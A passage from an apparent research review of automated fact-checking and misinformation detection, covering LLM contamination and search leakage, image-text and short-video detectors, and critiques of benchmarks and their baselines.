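A small classifier then uses that position to label the claim true or false. Each dataset supplied 200 claims for training and choosing the best layer, and another 100 for testing.

The method's accuracy ranged from 61 to 79 percent, depending on the model, on LIAR and FACTors, the collection from 39 fact-checking organisations. It usually beat asking the same model directly. The paper's text and table disagree about which of these two datasets some of the figures belong to. On AVeriTeC, the method's accuracy was between 52 and 69 percent, with no consistent advantage over asking the model directly.

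Barcelos and colleagues then applied the direction from one dataset to the others. Between LIAR and FACTors, accuracy typically fell by 5 to 10 percent of its original value. A detector with 70 percent accuracy would drop to between 63 and 66.5 percent, losing between a sixth and a third of its advantage over guessing on balanced data. The detector that Mosallanezhad and colleagues trained on PolitiFact and applied to GossipCop lost about three-quarters of its advantage.

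Directions from AVeriTeC transferred worse, with losses of up to 20 percent on FACTors and inconsistent results on LIAR. Barcelos and colleagues suggest that AVeriTeC's labels depend more on outside evidence. If a claim sounds plausible and only a document can disprove it, the model's activations for the claim alone may contain no sign that it is false.

LIAR's claims all come from PolitiFact, yet the direction found with them still worked on a much broader collection. This is partial evidence that what is learned from one site's claims can be useful elsewhere. One likely reason is that the direction comes from the contrast between two answers to the same claim, so the names and topics that appear most often on a site have less influence on it.

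The evidence is limited. With 100 test claims, an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger than the typical drop in accuracy between LIAR and FACTors. The pattern was fairly consistent across the eleven models, but they were all tested on the same few claims. Many of those claims are also old enough to be in the models' training data, so memorized verdicts may partly explain the direction of the difference.

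### When the search finds the verdict

Web search can give a model facts it lacks, but it can also return the published verdict that the model is being tested on. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked fifteen models to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings or reply that there was not enough information. Without search, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. The scoring is strict, since confusing False with Mostly False counts as a full error. Models designed to reason at length did little better.

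Web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50. However, 46 percent of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim, as did 44 percent of answers from a smaller version of GPT-4o. PolitiFact was also the source GPT-4o cited most. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being checked was among the top three results 96 percent of the time. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 233 percent, to as much as 0.90. They conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, and that curated databases are a promising way to provide it.

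That may be right for recurring claims, which are common. But in this test the models mostly had to find the matching article and copy its rating, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle claims that PolitiFact has not checked. Only about 6.5 percent of the claims on Snopes and PolitiFact match, so a system with just PolitiFact's archive would have no verdict to copy for most of what Snopes covers. It would depend more on one source than a trained classifier does, since the classifier at least gives every claim a score.

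Blocking fact-checking sites removes the most direct leak of the verdict, but other pages may repeat it or report later events. Lu and Setiawan therefore also removed evidence published after each claim. They gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per AVeriTeC claim, none from fact-checking sites. The model was 78.2 percent accurate when the evidence had to predate the claim and 84.4 percent accurate with no date limit.

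Hindsight explains only part of this gap. For 54 percent of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence dated early enough, so the model had nothing to read under the date limit. Its accuracy on these claims was 9.0 points higher without the limit. On the remaining claims, where the model had evidence either way, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as the most hindsight could have added. On QuanTemp++, a second dataset with few later pages, the date limit made no significant difference. Leakage of this kind seems to depend heavily on how the researchers collected the evidence.

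### Results on claims from after the cutoff

Testing models on claims that first appeared after their training ended doesn't guarantee an uncontaminated test. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025. They had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the models' evidence with the evidence professional fact-checkers had used. Depending on the model, 17 to 29 percent of the claims were potentially contaminated.

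New claims often concern old facts. One claim from November 2025 said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject this if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. Older facts may also have helped with some of the PolitiFact claims that Chen and colleagues tested, but such facts can't explain why RoBERTa improved.

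He and colleagues class such cases as contamination because they want to test whether a system can find evidence, but a user might reasonably call the same answer good fact-checking. The distinction still matters for predicting how a model will do on truly new events. With web search available, all six models had lower macro-F1 on the uncontaminated claims, by 2.2 to 11.3 points, though the drop was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

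Only 154 claims were uncontaminated for all six models. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro-F1, 55.9 percent, across three labels (supported, refuted and not enough evidence). Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, 63.6 percent. Always answering "refuted" would have had a higher accuracy, 68.2 percent, but a macro-F1 of only about 27 percent, so the models were more useful than repeating the most common label. Their ranking is uncertain because the set has just 19 supported claims.

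*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test and gives a better picture of search. It adds 1,000 claims each quarter from fact-checking organisations around the world. The researchers tested several models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, and excluded sources published after each claim. Each model scored claims from −1, for false or misleading, to 1, for acceptable. The error in the table is the average squared distance from the correct score, so a completely reversed verdict counts as 4 and always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1.

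| Model | Error on text-only claims, no search | Error on text-only claims, with search | Accuracy on all claims, no search | Accuracy on all claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.361 | 0.196 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.625 | 0.158 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.659 | 0.277 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.571 | 0.313 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.560 | 0.547 | 45.3% | 59.6% |

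Accuracy here is the share of all claims that a model put in the right one of three categories, the middle one being "uncertain". Most of the claims come with images or video. Search made the four newer models much more accurate on text but hardly helped GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table. If the date limit worked, the models probably didn't get these gains by copying verdicts, because a fact-check normally appears after the claim. But Lu and Setiawan warn that search engines' date filters can let later pages through.

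Rothermel and colleagues also tested the models without search on claims from 2020 onwards. Errors rose after each model's cutoff, including on text-only claims, unlike in Chen and colleagues' PolitiFact results. The design of VERITAS may explain the difference. Language models wrote about half of its claims by correcting false ones, because fact-checkers rate few claims as entirely true. A correction has the same subject as the false claim it replaced, so a sensational topic is a less reliable sign that a claim is false.

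The corrected claims also make VERITAS less like ordinary news. Language models also assigned the labels after reading the fact-checkers' articles, although human annotators agreed with 97.5 percent of a sample of 204. Even so, the VERITAS result is the best evidence here that a prompted model with search can work well beyond one fact-checking site, and it is much stronger evidence than a high score on old PolitiFact claims.

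### Search on unfamiliar material

A system that finds good evidence for one kind of claim may find poor evidence for another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared text-only systems on four datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, when it read only the claim and when it also read passages found by a standard keyword search.

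| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Claim only | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | News and politics | Web pages | 64.0% | 70.8% |
| SciFact | Written by scientific experts | Research abstracts | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts on climate | Research abstracts | 53.9% | 34.5% |
| ClimateFEVER | Climate claims | Wikipedia | 24.0% | 44.2% |

On ClimateCheck, retrieval lowered the model's accuracy to about that of random guessing. The posts are informal and share few words with the scientific abstracts that could confirm or refute them, so the search had little to match among 394,000 documents. A stronger commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence than without it.

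More elaborate retrieval did not solve the problem. SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition based on AVeriTeC, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on SciFact but 0.31 on ClimateCheck. A logistic regression given only the claims scored 0.59 on ClimateCheck. It was trained on ClimateCheck, so its score isn't evidence of transfer, but it suggests that many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims.

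When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant, the Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points on every dataset. Finding the right document was therefore a large part of the difficulty. A developer who moves a search-based system from PolitiFact claims to social media posts would need to test the search separately, since a model that is accurate with relevant evidence can still err when given irrelevant passages.

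## Can a text detector be extended to images by adding an image model?

Many of the posts that fact-checkers rate include a picture, which a text detector ignores. Developers can add an image model, but the combined detector has to learn to compare the picture with the words. Training on verdicts about written claims does little to teach this comparison, and several widely used tests don't measure whether the detector has learned it.

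### How detectors combine text and images

An image model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an encoding, much as a language model does with text. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP, a pair of models trained together so that a picture and a caption that describes it get similar encodings. CLIP encodes the image as 768 numbers, *v*, and the caption as another 768, *t*.

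The simplest way to combine them is to join the two lists end to end and train one classifier on the result. If the classifier is a logistic regression, the total it computes before squeezing it into a score is

$$z(v, t) = w_v \cdot v + w_t \cdot t + b$$

One part of this total depends only on the image and another only on the caption. The detector can catch a post if either of them looks suspicious alone, but it can't recognise a mismatch between a genuine picture and a true caption. Suppose that *M* and *C* are photographs of collapsed bridges in Murmansk and Chile, and that *m* and *c* are their correct captions. Whatever the weights are,

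$$z(M, m) + z(C, c) = z(M, c) + z(C, m)$$

A correct detector would have to give negative totals ("real") to both pairs on the left and positive totals ("fake") to both pairs on the right, which is impossible because the two sides are equal. Averaging the scores of separate text and image detectors fails for the same reason.

Papadopoulos and colleagues instead fed the encodings into a Transformer, a neural network whose attention layers adjust each encoding using the other. Some other designs include the element-by-element differences and products of the two encodings as extra inputs. These networks can represent a mismatch between text and image, but they will learn to detect one only if doing so helps predict the training labels.

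### What a verdict on the claim leaves unsaid

Reuters checked a claim that a photograph showed a railway bridge that had collapsed into water in 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. The photograph was actually from Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. Papadopoulos and colleagues made three pairs from the article and a similar photograph from Chile.

| Photograph | Caption | Label | What is wrong |
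|---|---|---|---|
| Murmansk bridge | Collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | True | Nothing |
| Murmansk bridge | Collapsed in 2022 during the war | Miscaptioned | The caption |
| Bridge in Chile | Collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | Out of context | The pairing |

A text detector must give the true pair and the out-of-context pair the same score, because their captions are identical. An image detector can't distinguish the true pair from the miscaptioned one. An image model trained on a simple "false" verdict for the miscaptioned post would learn to treat a genuine photograph as fake.

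Snopes has a Miscaptioned rating, which PolitiFact lacks. *Multimodal Online Manipulation* (Uryupina, 2024) studied 818 social media items that PolitiFact checked between January and September 2022. Only 18 percent of the items were text alone. PolitiFact rated 82 percent of all the items False or Pants on Fire. Annotators read PolitiFact's articles and recorded what role each picture or video played and what, if anything, was wrong with it.

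The collection included 158 photographs and other images, such as maps. About 35 percent of them only illustrated the claim. One post, for instance, announced the death of the football agent Mino Raiola alongside an ordinary photograph of him. For another 29 percent, the claim was about the image itself.

The annotators found nothing wrong with 37 percent of these images. Another 30 percent were genuine but miscaptioned, and under 10 percent were altered or fake. An image model using PolitiFact's ratings would therefore be trained mostly on genuine pictures, most of them labelled "fake". It could lower its training error only by using incidental features, such as who or what appears in them.

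Screenshots require a different skill because the attached material can be authentic while its content is untrue, as it was in 55 percent of the group made up of screenshots, links and threads. To judge a screenshot of a false headline, a detector has to read the headline and then check it like any other text.

PolitiFact's articles explain these faults, but a dataset that stores only the rating omits the explanations. Someone has to extract them from one to three pages of prose per claim, as Uryupina's annotators did.

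### Tests that one input can pass

A single-modality baseline is a model that sees only the text or only the image. If it does as well as a combined model, which sees both, the combined model's score is not evidence that it compares the text with the image. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran this check on tests that many earlier papers had used. The table shows accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Image only | Both |
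|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | VMU-Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| CHASMA-D | COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Fakeddit | Fakeddit | 90.9% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Fakeddit | COSMOS | 61.7% | 57.4% | 52.5% |

**VMU-Twitter** comes from a 2016 contest on verifying images in tweets. The image-only model beat the combined model by 4 points and also the best published multimodal system, at 83.1 percent. Many of the false tweets contain doctored pictures, so the words matter less. The 16,440 training tweets also share only 410 images, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. When the researchers gave the combined model one of the pictures with three different captions, it classified all three combinations as true.

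The test set has only 104 images, so a gap of 4 points could come from about four of them. But the gap persisted, with accuracy of 81.0 percent for images alone and 76.7 percent for the combined model, when the researchers corrected a flaw in earlier work, which had used the test data to choose model settings.

**COSMOS** has 1,700 image-caption pairs, half true and half misleading, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models in the table's second row were trained on CHASMA-D, a synthetic collection that matches genuine news photographs with misleading captions from Reddit. Adding the image lowered the text model's score on COSMOS by almost 11 points. In a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, 41 percent combined a false claim with a picture only loosely related to it, such as a generic photograph next to a claim about dead people voting. In these cases, the picture contributes nothing to the verdict.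 The text model may also have benefited from differences in house style, since the true captions come from news outlets and the misleading ones from Snopes.

**Fakeddit** is a much larger collection of Reddit posts, with labels that nobody checked individually. The combined model did best on Fakeddit's own test set, but its accuracy on COSMOS was only 2.5 points above guessing. Models given only the text or only the image did better on COSMOS. Much of the loss is probably because the labels mean different things in the two collections. In a rough check of 300 Fakeddit posts, the researchers judged about 40 percent to be memes, visual jokes and other material that people don't usually call misinformation, and another 41 percent to involve manipulated images. Only about 14 percent were misleading combinations of a picture and a caption.

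### Using each photograph and caption twice

The design of the VERITE benchmark removes much of this opportunity. It contains 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned pairs and 324 out-of-context pairs, built from 260 Snopes articles and 78 Reuters articles in the same way as the bridge example. Each genuine photograph appears once with its true caption and once with a false one, and nearly every true caption appears a second time with a wrong photograph.

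The researchers also left out claims with decorative pictures, removed words like "supposedly", and gave true and false captions the same form, with openings such as "An image shows".

This limits the accuracy of any model that uses only the text or only the image. A perfect text-only model could label all 338 false captions correctly, but it would have to label each true caption the same way wherever it appeared. Its highest possible accuracy is (338 + 338)/1,000, or 67.6 percent. For an image-only model, the limit is (324 + 338)/1,000, or 66.2 percent.

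No model came close to them in 2023. The best combined model was right 52.1 percent of the time across the three classes, compared with 43.7 percent for text alone and 34.8 percent for images alone after the same training. Always choosing one of the larger classes would score 33.8 percent. The combined model recognised 71 percent of the true pairs and 52 percent of the out-of-context pairs, but only 33 percent of the miscaptioned ones. The low score on miscaptioned pairs is a poor result for a developer starting from Snopes, because Snopes supplied miscaptioned pictures to the benchmark.

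Repeating captions appears to matter. When Papadopoulos and colleagues compared true pairs with miscaptioned pairs alone, each caption appeared only once, so text-only models could again use the wording. One of them scored 64.8 percent, against 58.4 percent for its counterpart that used both text and images.

Later detectors have reached about 80 percent on VERITE, but with an easier set of labels. Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report 79.6 percent for TRENT, which reads web evidence and chooses between "truthful" and "misinformation". That score can't be compared directly with 52.1 percent on three classes. Always answering "misinformation" would score 66.2 percent on a test that merges the two kinds of false pair and uses all 1,000 items.

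Cardullo, Teglia and Amerini (2025), in *A Parameter-Efficient Three-Branch Architecture for Multimodal Misinformation Detection with Limited Annotations*, report the same accuracy, 79.6 percent, and an F1 of 83.5 percent for a system that uses no outside evidence. A test split evenly between true and false pairs could not produce both figures, so most of the test pairs were probably false. On the full benchmark, always answering "misinformation" would give an F1 of 79.7 percent.

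VERITE also excludes pictures that only illustrate a claim, which were the largest group of photographs in Uryupina's PolitiFact data. A high score on it therefore doesn't show how well a detector handles a large part of what fact-checkers see. A detector for such posts should largely ignore the picture. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest sorting posts first, then sending each to a text, image or combined detector.

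### Finding biased items automatically

A dataset can contain some items that need both inputs and others that don't. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to identify them one at a time. One of their three methods compares an image-only, a text-only and a combined model on the same item. The benefit *V* of a set of inputs is the number of inputs if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The image's share of the benefit is

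$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{image}) + V(\text{both}) - V(\text{text})\big]$$

The text's share has the same form with the roles exchanged. An item counts as biased towards whichever input has the larger share, and as balanced if the shares are equal. A post announcing that Adolf Hitler has come back to life, for example, should come out as biased towards text. The formula gives these results when the combined model is right:

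| Image-only model | Text-only model | Image's share | Text's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 1.5 | Text bias |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 | Balanced |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | Balanced |

As the last two rows show, the measure treats an item that requires both inputs the same as one that can be judged from either input alone. A developer who kept only "balanced" items could therefore still end up with many that don't require comparing the two inputs.

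Of the other two methods, one traces which input most influences a large vision-language model's answer, and the other estimates how the answer would change if parts of the picture or text were missing. Lin and colleagues compared all three methods with human judgments on 300 items from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench, a partly AI-generated benchmark. Combining the methods' results by vote was more reliable than using any one method, but the results changed with the choice of detector. Their results agreed more on balanced items than on biased ones. Automatic checks may therefore help select items for a cleaner dataset, but they are less dependable for identifying what is wrong with the rest.

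### Image-text detectors on unfamiliar datasets

Even a dataset that requires a detector to use both image and text may teach it to recognize only one way of making false posts. In *CORE*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a detector to recognize something more general, which they call conflict. For example, a report that Donald Trump has won a football award conflicts with general knowledge about him. CORE starts from a language model that can also read images and trains it on 14,000 items. Each item is annotated with two conflicting elements and whether each comes from the picture, the caption or world knowledge.

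The researchers then held out each of four datasets in turn and trained on 3,000 examples from the other three. The table compares CORE with HAMMER, the most accurate of the earlier detectors in this test. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which CORE trained on 100 examples from the test dataset itself.

| Test dataset | Kind of false item | HAMMER, other datasets | CORE, other datasets | CORE, 100 examples from this dataset |
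|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | Genuine pictures with mismatched captions | 50.3% | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| DGM4 | Random changes to pictures or words | 47.2% | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| MMFakeBench | Twelve kinds of forgery | 54.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| MDSM | Edited pictures with AI-written text to match | 46.5% | 63.4% | 69.0% |

CORE clearly outperformed the older detectors, though part of its lead may come from extra training on annotated conflicts. But in every case, 100 training examples from the target dataset helped more than 3,000 from the others.

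Shen and colleagues also tested CORE on 100 false stories, mostly about events in 2025. It detected 74 percent of them, compared with 48 percent for HAMMER. The test included no real stories, so it measures only recall.

Mousavi, Abdollahinejad and colleagues (2025) report a much more optimistic result in *E-CaTCH*. Their detector groups posts into events and follows how each event develops over time. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on another without adjusting it.

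| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy when trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | Indian elections | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Fakeddit | COVID-19 | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Indian elections | Fakeddit | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| COVID-19 | Fakeddit | 89.1% | 95.5% |

There are good reasons to doubt that an image-text detector would generally lose as little accuracy from a change of source as these figures suggest. Only about 20 percent of the Indian election items are false, so always answering "real" would be right around 80 percent of the time. The paper reports only accuracy for the transfers, without precision, recall or another detector for comparison. The COVID-19 collection consists mainly of written claims with some images, and E-CaTCH replaces missing images with zeros, so the COVID-19 transfer depends mostly on text.

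The datasets may also share material, since all three come from social media. The Indian collection contains images that circulated on WhatsApp, and Lin and colleagues note that Reddit, the source of Fakeddit, gathers content from Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp. Some of the same pictures or rumours could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and Mousavi and colleagues report no check for duplicates.

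The transfers to Fakeddit are the hardest to explain. After training on Indian election images, E-CaTCH scored higher on Fakeddit than three published detectors trained on Fakeddit, at 87.5 to 88.8 percent. Fakeddit is full of memes and visual jokes, and it is unclear how a moderately sized set of election images would teach a detector to recognise them. Until someone repeats the test with duplicates removed and simple baselines included, the weaker results from COSMOS and CORE are a safer guide.

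### Fact-checkers' images and users' images

Fact-checkers' choices affect the kinds of images in a dataset as well as the subjects it covers. In *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) collected 26,979 X posts with images, in seven languages, that users had flagged through Community Notes. They compared these with AMMeBa, a collection of images from professional fact-checks, and used a vision-language model to sort the images in both by how they mislead.

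In AMMeBa, the most common problem was a mismatch, such as a genuine picture of the wrong event or person. On X, the largest group, with more than 7,000 posts, was "slanted" images, where the post gives a biased or exaggerated version of what the picture supports. For example, one post announced a ban on the DeepSeek app on all Apple and Google devices, but the attached screenshot was about app stores in Italy and some other countries.

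This is a difficult case for a detector trained on mismatches. The picture and the text are about the same app and event, so their encodings should be similar. The error is in the word "all", and finding it requires reading the screenshot closely.

Decorative pictures were the second-largest group on X but much rarer in the AMMeBa sample, because the researchers included only AMMeBa images that played an active part in the deception. AI-generated images were also rarer in AMMeBa, probably because most of that collection predates the recent surge in such images.

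The model's labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 79 percent correct, but accuracy was below 60 percent for one kind of slanted image. Two human annotators, working independently, agreed on the main category only 65 percent of the time. The broad contrast is probably sound, but exact shares would be less reliable.

The mix also varies by topic and language. Mismatched pictures were especially common in posts about conflict, while Japanese posts had an unusually large share of slanted images, many promoting earthquake predictions. A detector that works well on English posts with war photographs could still miss most of what users flag in Japanese posts.

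### What web evidence adds

Searching for outside evidence should help most with miscaptioned and out-of-context pictures, because a reverse image search can find where a photograph first appeared. Older benchmarks understate the difficulty because the search often returns the original article or a near copy, so a detector can check whether the post closely resembles the results without using the information in them.

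In Papadopoulos and colleagues' 2026 paper, a method based only on such similarity scored 80.5 percent on VERITE. A larger system scored 81.0 percent with this method included, the highest VERITE figure in the paper, and 71.0 percent without it.

The same paper introduces X-POSE, a harder collection of 5,704 posts from X, with labels from Community Notes. It excludes manipulated and AI-generated images. A vision-language model rewrote each post as a clear claim and a search query, and the researchers used the query and the image to retrieve articles. They then removed pages from publishers with low credibility ratings and from social media, the latter partly to avoid finding the note itself. The similarity method had a macro-F1 of 53.4 percent on X-POSE, which is close to guessing.

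TRENT compares the caption with the evidence, the image with the evidence, and the caption with the image. The table shows its macro-F1 with some inputs removed, on all 557 test posts and on the 120 whose notes had at least 90 percent "helpful" votes.

| Inputs | All test posts | Posts with high agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, image and evidence | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| No outside evidence | 59.2% | 63.3% |
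| No evidence from image search | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| No evidence from text search | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| No image | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Evidence raised the score by 3.9 points on all posts and by 7.5 points on posts with high agreement. Each gain is about as large as the margin of error on a single score from that test, so its exact size is uncertain. The image itself added more than the evidence did. Image search was more useful than text search on posts with high agreement, but text search was more useful on all posts combined.

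About half of the retrieved articles were published after the post being checked. When the researchers allowed only earlier evidence, the already low score dropped slightly, to 62.2 percent. It dropped slightly further, to 60.1 percent, when they also tested on posts from later than the training data.

Checking against the web has had clearer success on curated material. *MERIT* (2025) describes a four-stage system that beat the strongest untrained baselines on MMFakeBench, where human annotators were only 56.8 percent accurate. A comparison using the same underlying model indicates that the gain came from the system's design, which includes more than retrieval.

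Raw posts remain much harder than claims that fact-checkers have cleaned up. With search, Gemini 3 Flash was 90.5 percent accurate on the VERITAS claims, many of which include images or video, but its macro-F1 on X-POSE was 61.3 percent. The two tests differ in several ways. On X-POSE, the model was given excerpts that another model had selected, and some of the labels are doubtful. One post, a joke that a politician behind a protective screen looked frozen in an ice cube, counts as misinformation because of a single note that 185 of 192 voters had rated unhelpful.

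## What does video add that text and still images do not?

A video can mislead in every way a captioned photograph can, and in several more. *FakingRecipe* (Bu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese video from the COVID-19 pandemic about residents hanging out national flags. By the paper's reconstruction, the creator had no footage of such an event and so spliced together old clips from the internet, laid text over them and added an emotional song.

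The other examples in this table come from *FakeSV* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2022) and *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (Matos, Lima and colleagues, 2026).

| What a detector must handle | Example |
|---|---|
| Speech | Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, falsely said that his rival Lula had built three hydroelectric plants abroad |
| On-screen text | The story about the flags appears as text over the footage |
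| Editing within the picture | Altered frames show Emmanuel Macron almost lost in a garland of flowers in Polynesia |
| Sound | The song makes the flag video more moving |
| The order of shots | A video joins clips of two similar scenes from different events |
| A false passage in a long recording | A 55-minute video contains 16 false claims |

### What a transcript leaves out

The easiest way to use a text detector on video is to transcribe the speech. For the flag video, the transcript would contain little more than the song's lyrics. The detector would miss both the story, which is in the on-screen text, and the misleading evidence, which is the old footage. Software that reads on-screen text would recover the story, but not the age of the clips.

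Qi and colleagues report that 90 percent of the videos they examined required the on-screen text for a judgment, while only 2 percent required a separate transcript of the speech. The transcript was rarely needed partly because on-screen text often repeats what people say.

Even with the whole video, a detector sometimes needs outside information to recognize fake news. One video's title describes an emergency by West Lake in Hangzhou, with special police waiting for reinforcements, but the footage shows a police drill. Qi and colleagues' detector, SV-FEND, missed it despite using the text, sound, pictures, viewers' comments and publisher's profile.

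### FakeSV and FakeTT

To build FakeSV, Qi and colleagues started with 99,970 articles from several Chinese fact-checking sites, including one run by the internet company Tencent and one that belongs to a government regulator. They turned the articles about videos into 854 search queries for the short-video platforms Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok) and Kuaishou. After annotation and balancing, the collection had 1,827 fake videos, 1,827 real ones and 1,884 that debunk a rumour.

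Bu and colleagues built FakeTT in a similar way for English, but used only Snopes to find events. They took 365 false stories from Snopes reports that mentioned video and TikTok, then searched TikTok for each story. At least two annotators judged every video. FakeTT has 1,172 fake and 819 real videos about 286 events.

FakeTT's annotators could use articles other than Snopes's to establish that a video was fake, and they had to find official news reports before labelling one real. But every video, including the real ones, came from a search for a story that Snopes had debunked. Snopes staff mostly choose stories that people are already asking about, so FakeTT omits rumours that Snopes passed over and ordinary news that never attracted a rumour.

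A detector can also often guess a video's label by recognising the event it covers. Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Nip Rumors in the Bud*, found that one label outnumbers the other by more than four to one in 79 percent of FakeTT's events and 85.5 percent of FakeSV's. Testing on later videos doesn't rule this out, because old rumours return. SV-FEND was 79.3 percent accurate on FakeSV when the training and test videos covered different events, but 81.1 percent when the researchers split the videos by date.

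Production style is another cue. Bu and colleagues found that fake videos tend to have more emotional sound, fewer colours in their on-screen text and simpler editing. They suggest that the makers use emotional sound to attract viewers, and that the plainer text and simpler editing result from a shortage of footage and professional training. Honest amateurs may also lack footage and training, so their videos may have the same plain text and simple editing.

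The FakingRecipe detector uses such cues and was 85.4 percent accurate on later FakeSV videos and 79.2 percent on later FakeTT videos. The recall figures imply that the FakeTT test had 99 fake and 200 real videos, so always answering "real" would have scored 66.9 percent. About 33 percent of the test videos were therefore fake, compared with 59 percent in all of FakeTT, so the base rate had changed considerably by the test period.

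Most of the performance on FakeSV comes from text. A BERT model given only titles and on-screen text was 76.8 percent accurate, 2.5 points below SV-FEND with all its inputs. Removing the sound from SV-FEND lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. As with still images, a good score for a combined detector doesn't show that it makes much use of the additional inputs.

### Holding out one subject

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection*, tested detectors on subjects missing from their training data. They divided FakeSV into nine subjects: disasters, society, health, culture, politics, science, education, finance and the military. For FakeTT, they used the same subjects but combined the last three.

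Their example of a shortcut is a logo. In political news, a logo often means the video comes from an official outlet, but in health advertising almost every video has a product logo, whether or not its claims are true.

Guo and colleagues' system, DOCTOR, trains its sound and picture models to imitate a mixture of the two, so that neither input dominates. It also adds random noise to the combined features and learns to remove it, which is meant to keep only cues that work across subjects. Their comparison included three short-video detectors (FakingRecipe, SV-FEND and OpEvFake), two systems for text and images (MDFEND and MMDFND), and CMRF, a general method for handling new domains.

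DOCTOR had the highest accuracy on every subject. Its accuracy ranged from 77.2 percent on society and politics to 93.7 percent on the military on FakeSV, and from 70.3 percent on politics to 88.3 percent on culture on FakeTT. Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 3 to 4 percent over recent short-video detectors. DOCTOR's average lead over the next-best system on each subject is 1.6 points on FakeSV and 2.6 on FakeTT.

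DOCTOR seems to perform only slightly worse on subjects left out of its training. It averaged 83.3 percent across FakeSV's held-out subjects, compared with 84.9 percent in a test without held-out subjects. But the platforms, language and labelling method stayed the same, so the test gives little evidence of how well DOCTOR would work on another collection.

The FakeTT scores are also hard to interpret because the labels are uncertain. *RASR* (2026) lists only 495 fake videos and 1,497 real ones in the version of FakeTT that Guo and colleagues released. If Guo and colleagues used those labels in their own tests, a detector that always answered "real" would be about 75 percent accurate overall, which is higher than DOCTOR's accuracy on politics or disasters.

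### Moving to another video collection

Accuracy falls much further when detectors are trained on one collection and tested on another. Lang and colleagues tested this with FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC, which consists of YouTube videos from 2016 to 2018. The table shows some of the accuracies and a baseline calculated from the label counts.

| Trained on | Tested on | FakingRecipe | RADAR | Always "fake" |
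|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeTT | FakeSV | 62.5% | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| FakeSV | FakeTT | 61.1% | 64.7% | 58.9% |
| FakeTT | FVC | 60.2% | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| FVC | FakeTT | 62.0% | 65.5% | 58.9% |

On FakeTT and FVC, FakingRecipe barely beat a program that labeled every video fake. Language can't be the only obstacle, because both datasets are in English.

RADAR, Lang and colleagues' own system, adapts to the new collection without using that collection's labels. For each uncertain video, it finds similar ones that it can classify confidently and uses them as a guide. This helped in every transfer, but RADAR was still wrong about a third of the time.

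### False passages in long recordings

In a speech or interview, most of what the speaker says may be true, so a single label for the whole recording isn't very useful. Matos and colleagues instead tried to find the false passages in transcripts. Their main collection uses claims by Bolsonaro listed by Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation. Software transcribed the recordings in passages of up to 30 seconds and suggested matches with the listed claims, and two annotators checked the matches. This process identified 2,355 false passages among about 339,000, or 0.7 percent.

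The best detector, based on a Portuguese version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.68. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.50. The best detector's precision on false passages was 0.43. The paper gives its recall on those passages as 0.99, but this is incompatible with the other scores. If 0.99 is the recall for ordinary passages instead, the detector caught about 39 percent of the false ones.

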